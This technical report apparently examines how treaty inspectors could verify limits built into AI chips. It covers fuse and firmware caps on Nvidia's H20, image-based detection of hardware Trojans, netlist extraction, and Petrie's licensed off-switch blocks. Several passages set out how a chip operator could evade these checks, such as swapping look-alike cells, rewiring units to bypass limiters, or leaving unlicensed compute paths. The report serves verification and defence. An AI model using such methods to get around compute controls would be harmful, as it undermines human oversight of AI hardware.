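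Even a perfect image of the fuses would give only a string of ones and zeros. The inspector would need the manufacturer to explain which bit controls which unit, and would have to check the explanation by following the wires from the fuses to the units. The design might also include a second control that overrides the fuses, perhaps for factory testing. Finding an override would show that the limit is reversible, but ruling one out would require tracing every circuit that can turn a unit on.

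Sampling is also less informative for fuses than for the layout. A few photographs can establish how many units are on every die made from one set of masks, but the manufacturer sets the fuses separately on each chip. Reading the fuses on one H20 would not establish that the next has the same settings, and the imaging would ruin every chip the inspector checked.

A limit in firmware may leave no mark on the die. Firmware is the software that controls the chip's basic functions, and a processor usually loads it from a separate memory chip on the circuit board. If it caps the clock frequency or slows down the tensor cores, a limited and an unlimited chip can have identical dies. The exception is code that the designer has built into the die as read-only memory. Its ones and zeros are part of the layout, so they are the same on every chip and an analyst can read them from an image.

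The die may still contain evidence of how hard the firmware would be to replace. Many processors accept only firmware with a valid digital signature, and a circuit on the die checks that signature. Targeted analysis could confirm that this circuit exists. But the manufacturer has the signing key, so the check would only stop others from replacing the firmware.

Public sources do not say whether Nvidia restricted the H20's tensor cores with fuses, firmware or both. This may not matter much for US export controls, because the Chinese customer would like the extra speed but Nvidia controls the means of unlocking it. Under a treaty, however, the state that promised to limit a chip might also control the company that could remove the limit.

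Inspectors could notice later changes more easily if they recorded how each product behaves when new. The Bureau of Industry and Security already requires applicants for H200 licences to declare the chip's peak power consumption at its maximum TPP and to explain any change in the model's specifications since launch. An unlocked chip would probably draw more power than declared at full speed, although an operator could run it slowly while inspectors were present.

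### When a treaty should limit what is built

Counting the units on the die gives an upper bound on the number in use, whatever the fuses and firmware do. To turn this into an upper bound on TPP, the inspector also needs the most work a unit can do per cycle and a frequency that the chip can't exceed. Choosing that frequency takes judgement, but a rough figure is often enough. With all 144 units working, GH100 would reach a TPP of 4,800 at a clock frequency of 0.51 gigahertz. Every Hopper product runs much faster than that, so the count and the rate per unit are enough to show that the die has the circuits to exceed a limit of 4,800. To reach 21,000, it would need 2.23 gigahertz, 12% above the highest frequency listed for the H100 and H200. With a limit of 21,000, the inspector would therefore have to test how fast the chip can run before declaring it compliant.

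The bound also assumes that the die has no other arithmetic hardware. This is fairly safe for large amounts of hidden arithmetic hardware. To add 10% to GH100's TPP, a designer would need to hide as many multipliers as 14 compute units contain. Those multipliers would take up a lot of space, and the inspector could ask what any large unexplained area was for. A package with several processor dies needs a photograph of each die.

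The upper bound on memory bandwidth is the number of data connections on the die multiplied by the highest rate per pin that the interface supports. If the treaty covers only the package as sold, the inspector can instead calculate bandwidth from the memory stacks present and their rated speed.

A limit on what is built treats a deliberately weakened chip as a strong one. If inspectors counted GH100 dies by their built units, an H20 would have a TPP of 17,300, more than seven times its official figure and more than a standard H100. A country that bought H20s would use up its allowance seven times as fast. Manufacturers would also have less reason to salvage defective dies, since a die with 30 broken units would count the same as a perfect one.

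A treaty should therefore count only enabled units where the operator can't re-enable the others, for example because a foreign manufacturer controls both the fuses and the firmware. Where the operator or an allied company controls them, the treaty should count every unit on the die. It could allow a lower figure if the operator shows that the fuses are permanent and that no other circuit can override them. The side that knows how the fuses work would then have to explain them. If the operator would rather not disclose this, it can have a smaller die made with only the units it is allowed to use.

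## Four test chips compared with their design files: imaging one layer of the whole die

A low-magnification photograph is enough to count compute units, but not to show that someone has added a few hundred standard cells to a die or replaced a handful. Full extraction could reveal such changes, but it requires imaging dozens of layers. It takes less work to image only the transistor layer, across the whole die, at electron-microscope resolution. Software then checks whether the cell at each position is the one listed in the reference layout, the layout file the inspector receives for comparison.

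Imaging one layer takes about a thirtieth as much microscope time as full extraction. Preparation is also simpler, because the analyst can leave the wiring in place and thin the silicon from the back until the transistors are visible. The analyst also doesn't have to work out what the circuit does, only whether the chip matches its design file.

### Ten changes in each design

The best public test of this method is a German-Belgian study from 2023, which looked for hardware Trojans (unwanted changes made to a circuit during design or manufacture). *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, provides the images and layout files of the study's four chips, made at the 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre nodes.

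Thorben Moos had designed the chips during his doctorate, so the team had both the silicon and the original files. The team couldn't alter the finished chips, so Moos altered the files instead, and his colleagues searched for the discrepancies without knowing what or where they were, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023). The comparison produces the same mismatch whether the chip or the file has changed. But because no factory had to make a working altered chip, the study tested only detection, not the difficulty of tampering.

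Moos replaced ten cells in each design file with different cells of the same size. Four were filler cells, which close gaps in a row and have no logic function. Fillers matter because they occupy the space where someone could most easily add a circuit. In the other six cases, he replaced one working cell with another.

The searchers took several thousand images, each overlapping its neighbours by 10%. Software stitched the images together and aligned them with the layout. It then compared each cell with a reference picture of its type, the expected positions of the vias that join its transistors to the lowest wires, or both.

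| Node | Filler changes found | Standard-cell changes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 11 |
| 28 nm | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 343 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. The software raised 496 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or about one for every 3,000. An analyst could check them by eye in about a day.

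The method detected all 16 filler changes, which is encouraging for an inspector looking for hidden circuits. Adding a block of 40,000 transistors would require putting thousands of working cells where the layout shows fillers or other cells. Even if the software missed half of them, it would still find thousands of discrepancies close together. The method is much less reliable at detecting a change to only one or two working cells, and such a change might be enough to disable a control.

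The three missed changes were all on the 28-nanometre chip. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum attribute the misses partly to image quality. At that scale, a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells. The researchers expected better results from a clean room and a microscope designed for imaging chips, but they could not tell whether poor images were the main cause or whether some 28-nanometre cells looked too similar. Better equipment would solve only the first problem for inspectors.

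### Averaging fifty copies of a cell

A 2026 reanalysis of the same images tried to separate the two causes. At least one member of the original team took part, so the reanalysis is not fully independent. However, its code is public, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *Accepted Artifacts* lists it among the submissions whose results an evaluation committee reproduced. Reproducible results are rare in this field. In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers on reverse engineering chips and could reproduce key results from only seven.

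From each picture, the researchers kept only the positions of the vias, which appear as bright dots. For each cell type, they picked 50 copies on the chip at random and shifted their dot patterns until as many dots as possible lined up. They counted two dots as matching if they were less than half the chip's minimum feature spacing apart. Dots that appeared in most of the copies became the reference pattern for that type, and the software discarded the rest as noise.

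Averaging makes these patterns far more reliable than any single image. If the software detects a particular via in 80% of the images, the chance that it misses the via in at least half of 50 copies of the cell is about two in a million. The researchers also checked each pattern by hand and had to correct fewer than 10% of them.

They then measured how similar two cell types look:

similarity = vias that match ÷ all vias in the two cells, counting each matching pair once

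A score of 1 means that the two patterns are identical. Two versions of an OR gate, for example, had 16 vias in total, and 12 of them matched, so their score was 0.75. The researchers compared only cells with the same width and different functions, because a cell of a different width would not fit the gap, and swapping two cells with the same function would not change the logic.

To search for changes, the software compares each cell on the die with the patterns of all the plausible types. It flags a cell if another type fits clearly better than the one in the layout. The 2023 software flagged cells that fitted their own type poorly. The new rule is less sensitive to dirt, because a stray bright spot makes a cell fit every type slightly worse and does not favour a particular wrong one.

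| Node | Average similarity | Pairs with identical patterns | Standard-cell changes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 0.37 | 0 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | 5 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method found all 24 standard-cell changes, including the three that the original team missed. False alarms fell by about three quarters on the 90 and 28-nanometre chips. They rose slightly on the 40-nanometre chip and much more on the 65-nanometre one, where the software misidentified bright blemishes as vias. Comparing whole pictures had worked well on that chip because the insulating trenches around the transistors stood out clearly. The researchers therefore recommend using the two methods together.

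Finding all 24 changes is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 12%, at 95% confidence, if the changes were a random sample of those an adversary might make. For the six changes at 28 nanometres alone, the upper limit is 39%. A competent adversary would not choose changes at random, so these limits might not apply.

### Cells that look the same

The researchers also tested how the method would fare against an adversary who swapped the most similar cells. At each node, they took the ten most similar pairs and simulated swaps by comparing every copy of one cell with the pattern of the other. On the 90-nanometre chip, the new method caught almost all swaps except those within the most similar pair, which it could not recognise. On the 28-nanometre chip, it missed most swaps within the five identical pairs but did much better on the other five. The 65-nanometre chip had no identical pairs,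 but the software still missed about half the swaps in two of the ten.

All four chips contained cells with different functions that were practically impossible to tell apart in these images. Most of the similar pairs are a logic gate and its inverted counterpart, which outputs a 0 wherever the first outputs a 1. Where the via patterns are identical, a sharper image of the vias would not help. The researchers confirmed with a test design, which they did not manufacture, that swapping such cells could defeat a chip's security protections.

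On the 28-nanometre chip, the five identical pairs involve nine cell types with about 9,600 copies in total. The four chips averaged more than 375,000 cells each, so an inspector who found no discrepancy would still be unsure of the function of roughly one cell in 40.

Both the images and the cells contributed to the missed changes, which answers the question left over from 2023. The changes were not completely hidden, since the reanalysis recovered them from the existing images. But the 28-nanometre reference patterns were more alike than those of the other chips even after averaging, which removes nearly all the noise. The researchers suggest that tighter packing makes cell layouts more regular, and expect the problem to get worse at more advanced nodes.

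The evidence for this trend is weak. Average similarity barely changed between 90 and 40 nanometres, so the prediction rests on a single 28-nanometre library. It may well be right, since designers of newer cells have less freedom in layout, but someone needs to repeat the measurement on FinFET libraries. Karadağ and colleagues describe a major gap between the process nodes that academic researchers study and those that industry uses.

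### From a test chip to an AI processor

An AI processor might contain 5 billion standard cells, assuming 40 billion logic transistors and eight transistors per cell. If the software raised false alarms at the same rate as in the 28-nanometre reanalysis, the inspector would have to check about 1.2 million of them, which would take about 3,400 hours at ten seconds each. Inspectors would need a second automatic test to sort the alarms, or would have to start with the ones where another cell type fitted much better. Starting with those would save time but make it more likely that a subtle change stays at the bottom of the list.

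Computing time is less of an obstacle. Locating the vias on the 28-nanometre chip took 20 hours on a laptop. The same program would need about 30 years for 5 billion cells, but the work is easy to split up, and a thousand such laptops could finish it in 11 days. A single microscope would need 37 days to record the images.

Keeping the die clean might be harder. A hair that covers a row of cells leaves a strip unchecked, and an operator could later say any missing evidence was under the hair. The inspector should report what share of the die the images covered and image the missed areas on another die. This assumes the fab made both dies from the same masks.

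### Keeping look-alike cells out of the design

The simplest remedy is for designers to avoid cells that have a look-alike. Most logic functions can be built in several ways, so design software can usually produce a circuit without a few cell types. When the researchers excluded all nine problematic types from a 28-nanometre test design, the circuit's area increased by 0.013%, its power use increased by 0.022%, and its timing worsened by 0.047%.

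The foundry would still have the excluded cells in its library, so someone could insert one. But the inserted cell would have to replace one that looks different, and the comparison should reveal the swap. The researchers also want foundries to adopt a design rule that no two cells in a library have the same via pattern. Cells with similar patterns would still cause some misses, so it would be better for the rule to require a larger difference.

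A treaty could require this for future chips with almost no extra work or overhead. Each library needs to be assessed only once. Software can then confirm in seconds that a reference layout contains none of the excluded types, because it checks a file rather than the silicon. The overhead might be higher for a processor tuned for speed, since the test design ran at only 50 megahertz. The remedy does not help with AI chips already in use.

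### Would a second layer help?

For existing chips, an inspector could look more closely at only the ambiguous cells. On the 28-nanometre chip, imaging 9,600 cells at ten seconds each would take about 27 hours, which is practical, but it is difficult to know which layer to image.

The obvious candidate is the lowest metal layer, M0 or M1 depending on the process. The researchers think it would distinguish some similar pairs but not the most troublesome ones. The identical pair on the 90-nanometre chip has contacts in the same places, and the researchers expect little or no difference in the wires just above them. Exposing that layer from the front is also expensive, and comparing wire shapes is harder than comparing dots.

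Two cells that compute different functions must still differ physically somewhere, perhaps in the shape of the gates or in the doping, the impurities that determine how the silicon conducts. An inspector with the full layout of the cell library could look up the difference before preparing the die. Without that layout, the inspector would have to find the difference by taking a few examples apart layer by layer.

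Doping doesn't show up in ordinary images, but some electron-microscope techniques can detect it, and the researchers suggest using them where the stakes justify the cost. An article in EDFA (2025), a magazine for failure analysts, describes removing the layers of 10-nanometre chips from the back. This exposes the transistors early and lets the analyst examine some of the doped regions before touching the wiring. These regions, called wells, each hold many transistors, so an analyst probably couldn't use an image of them to distinguish two look-alike cells. But the approach shows that an analyst can keep working from the back after imaging the transistors, instead of starting again on a second chip.

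Random checks would not save much of this effort if the inspector feared a single altered cell. The inspector would do better to concentrate on the circuits that matter to the agreement, such as the logic that switches the chip off when its licence expires. A block of 40,000 transistors might contain 10,000 small cells. If ambiguous cells were as common there as on the 28-nanometre chip, the block would contain about 250 of them, and an inspector could check them all.

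### When the reference layout is the problem

A perfect match shows that the fab built what the file describes. If the file includes a forbidden circuit or leaves out a required one, a chip with the same fault will still match. In the usual hardware Trojan case, a designer trusts the file and suspects the fab. Under a treaty, the inspector may suspect the operator who supplied the file, and then has to examine the design as well as the chip.

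That second job needs no microscope, because an engineer with the full layout file can extract the netlist in software, without the errors caused by dust or blurred images. The comparison is valuable because it moves the difficult question from the silicon to a file that software can search completely. But a complete layout contains the whole design, so operators will be reluctant to hand it over.

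The comparison alone requires much less information. The files that Puschner and colleagues released show only the outline of each cell and an anonymous label shared by all cells of the same type. They omit the wiring and the names of the logic functions. An operator might accept sharing this much, but an inspector could not tell from it whether the design complied with a treaty.

Anonymous labels also create a loophole. If the reference patterns come from the chip's own images, the software finds cells that differ from others with the same label, so it would miss a case where every cell with that label was really another type. Deriving the patterns from the foundry's cell library would close this loophole if the inspector trusted the foundry and knew which library cell each label stood for.

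Imaging only the transistor layer leaves gaps even when the inspector has a genuine, complete design file. The chip's wiring could differ from the file, and the inspector would have to reconstruct the connections to notice. The published layouts also cover only the areas with standard cells. On an AI processor, the memory arrays, the external interfaces and the fuses would need separate checks.

Before the inspector chooses a chip, the operator should have to submit a cryptographic commitment to the layout, a value that fixes the file without revealing it. Otherwise, an operator who learned which chip the inspector had picked could supply a file that matched it, while other chips followed a different design.

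## Reconstructing a complete netlist from a test chip

An inspector who wants to check a chip's wiring, or who has no reference layout to compare the chip with, needs a netlist.

The closest public example comes from German research. *Integrated Flow for Reverse Engineering of Nanoscale Technologies* (2019) described an extraction process for chips at 45 nanometres and below. A longer version, *Verification of physical designs using an integrated reverse engineering flow* (2020), applied the process to a physical chip, measured the error in the recovered layout against the design file, and identified a module for elliptic-curve cryptography, a common method of encrypting and signing data. The work continued in the RESEC project, whose partners include the chipmaker Infineon and the Technical University of Munich. RESEC aims to develop a complete process for chips at 40 nanometres and below,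 and its test design contains hardware Trojans that the researchers inserted. Lippmann, Bette and colleagues described interim results in *Physical and Functional Reverse Engineering Challenges for Advanced Semiconductor Solutions* (2022).

### Stripping and imaging the layers

As Karadağ and colleagues describe, analysts often start by cutting a cross-section through one die to learn what each layer is made of and how thick it is. They then strip a second die from the top by etching, polishing or bombarding it with ions, imaging each layer before removing it. Even if each removal succeeded 99% of the time, a process with 30 removals would ruin about one die in four.

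An electron microscope can photograph only a small part of a layer at once, so a single layer can require up to 1,000 images (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026, in *CRESS*). An 800-square-millimetre AI processor would need about 500,000 images per layer at five nanometres a pixel, even with 64-megapixel images.

The number of images may not be the main obstacle for a well-funded inspectorate. According to *Hardware Trust and Assurance through Reverse Engineering*, by Botero, Wilson and colleagues, microscopes with many electron beams could produce petabytes of data in a day. At one byte per pixel, images of all 30 layers of the processor would total about one petabyte. Even at a tenth of a petabyte a day, such a microscope would finish in ten days, compared with the three years estimated earlier for a single slow microscope. But these machines are scarce and cost several times as much as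 ordinary ones, and the analyst would still have to strip the die and interpret the images.

Software stitches the images of each layer together and adjusts all their positions at once, so that small errors don't build up across the die. It also has to line up each layer with the next, using features that appear in both. The tolerance is roughly half the distance between neighbouring wires, because a via misplaced by more than that seems to touch the wrong wire. For the lowest wires on Huawei's Kirin 9030, the tolerance would be about 16 nanometres.

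### From pictures to gates

The software next has to identify which pixels show wires and which show vias. Older programs relied mainly on brightness. Newer ones use neural networks, but a network trained on one chip often works poorly on another because materials, shapes and image quality vary. Some researchers train networks on artificial images generated from layout files. An inspector could do this with the operator's reference layout, but a network trained only on the expected shapes might misread the unexpected ones the inspector is looking for.

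Researchers often score this step by the share of pixels the software labels correctly, which can be misleading. In a wire 1,000 pixels long and three pixels wide, a false gap two pixels long mislabels only six of 3,000 pixels, or 0.2%, but it breaks the connection. Karadağ and colleagues recommend counting electrically significant differences instead, an existing measure that few researchers use.

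Identifying the cells takes less manual work than the size of the die suggests. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019) explains that an analyst has to work out each cell type's function only once, and software can then find the copies. A large processor may have billions of cells but only hundreds or thousands of types. If the software can't recognise whole cells, it can extract individual transistors and group them into gates later.

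The software assembles the netlist by following the wires and vias from each cell's output to the inputs they reach. The result is a graph with gates as points and connections as lines. It has no names or labels, and researchers call it a "sea of gates".

### Finding the elliptic-curve module

The German researchers divided this graph into blocks of circuitry and then looked for the cryptographic module. Such blocks can be found because gates in the same module usually have more connections to each other than to the rest of the chip, and designers tend to place them close together. The bits of one stored number usually share control signals, so software can also group them into registers.

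The 2019 paper cites an earlier method by Werner, Lippmann and colleagues for finding cryptographic circuits. According to Karadağ and colleagues, the method groups densely connected gates, refines the groups using other structural features, and relies on an analyst to inspect a drawing of the graph. Elliptic-curve modules are fairly easy to find this way because their registers and arithmetic circuits are unusually wide. They typically work with numbers of about 256 bits, while most processor arithmetic uses 64 or fewer. A treaty inspector might search for the same structures, because many chips use elliptic curves to check digital signatures on firmware or licences.

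To establish how much work an AI chip can do, an inspector would mainly look for adders and multipliers. Software can find adders by looking for characteristic chains of gates that carry from one digit to the next. It can also determine the order of the inputs, because the lowest digit of a number can affect every digit of the sum, while the highest can affect only the top digit. The number of inputs then gives the bit length, which is one of the factors in TPP. A mathematical proof can confirm that the recovered circuit behaves as, for example, a 16-bit multiplier for every input.

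Progress beyond individual modules has been much slower. Karadağ and colleagues found little work on combining the modules into a description of the whole algorithm, and only manual methods for working out the algorithm's purpose. Hepp and colleagues distinguish partial identification of a chip's functions from complete identification, which they define as a perfect reconstruction. Partial identification would be enough to show that a chip contains a certain multiplier or signature check, but an inspector who had to account for every circuit on the die would need complete identification.

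### One wrong via in a million

A perfect netlist is difficult to produce because a die has so many connections. If the software gets one via in a million wrong, the netlist of a chip with 10 billion vias will have 10,000 errors. An AI processor with 5 billion cells would probably have more than 10 billion vias, since even a gate with two inputs needs at least three connections to the wiring.

The same error rate matters much less for a small block. A required control circuit with 10,000 cells might have 100,000 vias, so the expected number of errors is 0.1 and there is a 90% chance that the netlist has none. The same chance with 10 billion vias would require an error rate of about one in 100 billion.

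Extracting several dies can help. Suppose an inspector images three dies made from the same masks and accepts whatever at least two of them show. If *p* is the error rate on each die and the errors are independent, the rate after voting is about

3*p*²

For *p* = 1 in a million, this is three in a trillion, so the expected number of errors among 10 billion vias falls from 10,000 to 0.03. Karadağ and colleagues agree that perfect results require multiple samples. Voting works well against errors from dust and scratches, which land in different places on each die, but it does little when two wires are so close together that the software confuses them every time. The inspector should therefore first measure how often the same errors recur on different dies of a chip whose layout is known.

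### Errors that break electrical rules, and errors that don't

In *Comparing Circuit Connectivity Between All-Metal GDS Layouts*, Harris, Larson and colleagues describe how flaws in the images cause errors in the reconstructed circuit. They did the work at Sandia National Laboratories for RAVEN, a US intelligence research programme on microscopes for checking chips. Wires that look thicker than they are can merge with their neighbours and create a false short circuit, while a narrow wire that looks too thin can split and create a false open circuit. Dirt can appear as metal that isn't there, and two badly joined images can make the wires that cross between them appear broken.

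Software can find many of these errors without information about the chip's purpose. In ordinary digital logic, each input needs exactly one source. An open circuit usually leaves an input with no source, and a short circuit usually gives it two that can conflict. Some designs break this rule on purpose, for example where several circuits take turns using one wire, so an analyst has to know the exceptions.

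| Error in the netlist | Result | Would electrical rules catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed via or broken wire | An input has no source | Usually |
| Two wires merged | Two outputs drive one wire | Usually |
| One of two parallel vias missed | The connection is unchanged | No, but it does no harm |
| Wire broken and joined to its neighbour | An input has the wrong source | Often not |
| AND gate taken for a NAND gate | The gate gives the opposite result | No |

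The errors in the last two rows are dangerous because the netlist still looks like a valid circuit. If the rules caught 99% of 10,000 errors, 100 would remain, and any of them could change what the circuit appears to do. One might make a working shutdown circuit look disconnected, or make a disconnected one look as if it works. Look-alike cells, which also defeated the one-layer comparison, cause errors that hide a disconnection.

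A mathematical check of a module's function can expose some of these errors. If a circuit behaves like a multiplier except in one output bit, the analyst has good reason to recheck the images. But the analyst shouldn't correct the netlist just to match the expected function, because someone may have altered the real circuit. If an inspector finds a suspicious connection and the operator says it is an imaging error, the inspector should go back to the original images and, if they are unclear, check the same place on another die.

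Karadağ and colleagues found that almost all algorithms for analysing netlists assume the netlist is error-free. They recommend testing these algorithms on netlists with realistic errors.

A reference layout makes errors much easier to find. Harris and colleagues cut the reference layout into patches and follow each wire from the edge of a patch to every other edge it reaches. They do the same for the layout recovered from the microscope images and count the missing or extra connections. The count also measures how much damage an error does. In their examples, a single break in one wire removed three connections, and a single break in another removed four. The larger of their test patches measured 30 by 78 micrometres and had 22 layers. An 800-square-millimetre die would contain about 340,000 such patches, but computers could check many in parallel.

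### What the netlist leaves out

A correct netlist shows what is connected to what, and therefore what the logic does with any input. Photographs can show that a die has a signature checker and 144 compute units, but a netlist can show whether the checker's output can stop the units and whether another circuit can override it.

Even so, two chips with the same netlist can behave differently if their firmware or fuse settings differ, so the inspector would have to read those separately.

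An inspector can also learn little about analogue circuits, such as those that generate the clock or send signals to the memory, from a netlist of logic gates. Their behaviour depends on quantities such as transistor size, resistance and voltage, so the inspector would still need to run the chip to find its top speed.

Some physical changes may not appear in the netlist. One of Hepp and colleagues' case studies is a hardware Trojan made by changing the doping of transistors. Changing only the doping can leave every wire and via where the design puts it, so software working from ordinary images would recover the original netlist.

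### Extracting one compute unit out of 144

Because AI chips repeat the same compute unit many times, an inspector can extract one copy in full and check that the others match it. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* notes that an analyst can select a region of interest and ignore the rest of the chip. We estimated earlier that a slow microscope would take six and a half hours per layer to image one of the 144 units on Nvidia's GH100 die. At that rate, it could image 30 layers of the unit in about eight days, compared with three years for the whole die.

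If the die has 10 billion vias, each unit can have at most about 69 million, so one error in a million would leave no more than 69 errors in its netlist. Because the units repeat, the inspector can look for these errors by comparing images of three units on one die instead of imaging three dies. Every difference needs a second look, because it could be a speck of dust or a real alteration to one unit, and an automatic majority vote would discard both.

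A low-magnification photograph and images of the transistor layer could reveal most differences in the cells of the remaining units, but not in their wiring. To check the wiring, the inspector would have to image it in those units too. Software could compare these images directly with the first unit's, without identifying cells or tracing connections. That would save most of the analysis but little of the microscope time, since the units take up much of the die.

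Checking a random selection would be quicker if an operator had to alter many units to gain anything. Suppose 14 of the other 143 units had been rewired to bypass a limiter. If the inspector compared 27 randomly chosen units on every layer, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of the 14 was among them. This would take about seven months on the slow microscope, or much less on a faster one. If only one unit had been rewired, the inspector would have to compare 136 units for the same 95% chance.

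This approach assumes that the units are copies, possibly mirrored or rotated, and that the inspector can account for any intended differences. It also assumes that whatever the treaty restricts is inside the unit. The circuits that distribute work, supply the clock and connect the units to memory are mostly outside the unit, so the inspector would have to extract a limiter there separately.

Where a wire leaves the extracted unit, the netlist shows an input without a source, which looks just like an imaging error. The inspector should list every wire that crosses the unit's border and compare the list with those of the other units. The patch method from Sandia treats cut wires similarly. The inspector would also need to trace important wires, such as the one that switches the unit off, to their source elsewhere on the die.

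### The most advanced chips in the public record

Most published research on extracting circuits from chips concerns chips much older than today's AI processors. Karadağ and colleagues found that the papers mainly cover the 180 to 28-nanometre nodes, which manufacturers introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four cover FinFET chips, at 22 nanometres or below, and none cover chips with the newer transistors whose gates surround the channel. These counts include work on any stage of extraction, so a paper about FinFET chips may not have produced a netlist. Another 39 papers don't disclose the node.

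*Multi-Partner Project* (Lippmann, Baehr and colleagues, 2025) describes RESEC's goal as a complete process for 40 nanometres and below, the same range as in 2022, and reports advances in sample preparation, image recognition and netlist analysis. Forty nanometres is therefore the safest estimate of the node at which public research supports the whole sequence from die to functional modules. The backside delayering mentioned earlier was done on more advanced 10-nanometre chips, but it covers only layer preparation, the first stage of an extraction.

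Commercial and government laboratories may well be ahead of this. Pawlowicz (2016) was already addressing the problem in *Large Scale Integrated Circuit Schematic Reconstruction Below 14 nm*, a conference talk for TechInsights. In the United States, the research organisation Battelle works on it with the Air Force Research Laboratory. Kimura, Waite and colleagues (2021) explain in *Applied Failure Analysis Tools and Techniques Toward Integrated Circuit Trust and Assurance* that they are interested because a designer usually can't watch the foundry make the chip, and ordinary tests can't cover everything a chip with billions of transistors might do. But neither the subject of a talk nor a reason for doing the research is evidence of a complete netlist, so a treaty shouldn't assume that one is available on demand for a current AI processor.

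Karadağ and colleagues point out that a government agency can't independently verify a contractor's results if the tools and data are proprietary. A state would have even less reason to accept a netlist from a laboratory its rival had hired. Sharing the software might also require export approval, because the European Union could classify such tools as having both civilian and military uses.

The parties could instead test the laboratory on a chip whose layout they know. They should make it at the same node as the chips under inspection, with a similar density of cells and wiring, and include some changes unknown to the laboratory. Comparing the laboratory's netlist with the chip's actual netlist would give an error rate for each type of mistake, including those that electrical rules don't catch. The parties could then judge how large a block the laboratory can extract reliably, and how many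 copies of it the laboratory needs to image.

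## A required off-switch and a suspected back door: presence, connection and absence

An AI agreement might require every advanced chip to contain an off-switch, a circuit that can stop the chip from working, though this is only a proposal so far. A government that buys chips from a rival may worry that the seller has already put one in, and China and Nvidia are in a dispute over this suspicion about the H20. An examiner would look for similar things in both cases, but would need much more evidence to conclude that a chip has no off-switch than to conclude that it has one.

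### A chip with 10,000 locks

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, September 2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each AI processor. Each block controls one simple but necessary operation and performs it only with recent permission. The chip is off by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in a shielded building with no internet connection.

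To obtain a licence, a block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The chip's owner passes the nonce to an authoriser, which might be a national regulator or a group of treaty members. The authoriser signs the nonce with a private key and sends back the result as a licence. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry and, if it is valid, adds a fixed amount to a counter called the usage allowance. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, and each operation reduces it by one. When it reaches zero, the block stops the operation it controls.

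An old licence doesn't work, because it is valid only for the nonce it was issued for. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, at two licences a day per block, would use about 36 trillion licences in five years. With 128-bit nonces, the chance that a new nonce matches one of those is about one in 10 trillion trillion.

The signature checker takes up most of the block. A compact one for elliptic-curve signatures needs about 9,000 gates, while the random number generator needs fewer than 100. At 40,000 transistors a block, 10,000 blocks would equal 0.5% of the H100's transistor count. If a designer spread them evenly over a die like Nvidia's GH100, each of the 144 compute units would have about 69 blocks, and neighbouring blocks would be less than 0.3 millimetres apart.

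The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with a billion dollars and no state backing, which wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. A treaty inspector, by contrast, might face a state that helps to design and make the chips. For changes made during design or manufacture, the paper recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a statistical sample of the finished chips, but it does not explain how.

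### Finding the blocks

If the operator supplies the coordinates, confirming that the blocks are there is fairly easy. The 10,000 blocks cover about four square millimetres in total. The slow microscope from the earlier examples could image them on one layer in four and a half hours and on 30 layers in less than six days, compared with three years for the whole die. This doesn't count the time spent moving between blocks. The analyst would also still have to strip the die as evenly as for full extraction.

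As with compute units, the inspector can extract one block in full and compare images of the other blocks with it. Petrie recommends using several layouts and several types of block, so that one flaw can't unlock the whole chip. The inspector would then need to extract one block of each version.

The images should also show the public key, because an otherwise correct block with the wrong key could accept licences that the operator had signed. The proposal puts the key in read-only memory that is part of the layout, so reading it on a few chips is enough. Some of the alternative blocks rely on a secret that the authoriser shares with the chip. The factory writes the secret into antifuses, which form a connection when set, and can write a different one on every chip. These blocks are harder to inspect, and an inspector who read a secret might also be able to forge licences, which reading a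 public key would not allow.

### Following the wires out of a block

A signature checker can work correctly but control nothing if its output isn't connected to anything. To rule this out, the inspector has to trace the connections from the checker to the allowance counter, from the counter to the operation it controls, and from there to the rest of the chip. The simplest operation Petrie suggests is a switch that sends data left or right depending on the first bit of its address. The paper proposes placing the switch's transistors beside the security logic, so that anyone tampering with one risks damaging the other. This also makes inspection easier, because the most important wires stay within a small area.

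The inspector might be able to trace a few suspicious wires without reconstructing everything around them. In *Circuit Tracing on Integrated Circuit Using FIB Passive Voltage Contrast Effect*, Krechmer, Sorkin and colleagues (2015) traced connections under an ion beam, using the same kind of brightness differences that might reveal a punctured fuse.

Imaging 30 layers of a 50-micrometre square around each block takes the microscope about five minutes per block. A wire that carried data around the switch could lie outside that square, so the inspector would also have to follow the data wires to the next gate on either side. Look-alike cells are a particular problem here because if a gate is really the inverted version of what it appears to be, the switch might run when the allowance is zero and stop when it isn't.

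A test on a working chip could catch that mistake. Since each block needs its own licence, a tester could withhold one licence at a time and see whether a calculation fails. After 10,000 trials, the tester would know whether every block on that chip can stop a calculation, and the chip would still be usable. But a different program might be able to avoid the circuits that the blocks control.

### No compute unit without a licence

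Petrie lists such a program among the possible attacks and recommends auditing the layout to check that several blocks control every path that computes or moves data. With the full layout file, an engineer could do most of this audit in software by extracting the netlist, deleting every switch that a block controls, and searching for any remaining route from the memory interface through a multiplier and back. If no route remains, no compute unit in that design can do useful work without a licence.

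Verifying the same claim for the silicon takes far more imaging. A single extra wire could restore a route, and it could be almost anywhere, so the inspector would have to compare every wiring layer of the whole die with the file.

A treaty would lose little by requiring that less than 1% of a chip's computing power be available without a licence, instead of none. This slightly weaker claim is much easier to check because the chip has so many blocks. To free one of the 144 compute units, an operator would have to bypass about 69 blocks, or 0.7% of the total. If the inspector traces 430 randomly chosen blocks, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 69 is among them. At five minutes each, this takes a day and a half of imaging. Freeing half the chip would require bypassing about 5,000 blocks, and ten random traces would miss all of them only one time in a thousand.

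### Signals that reach every block

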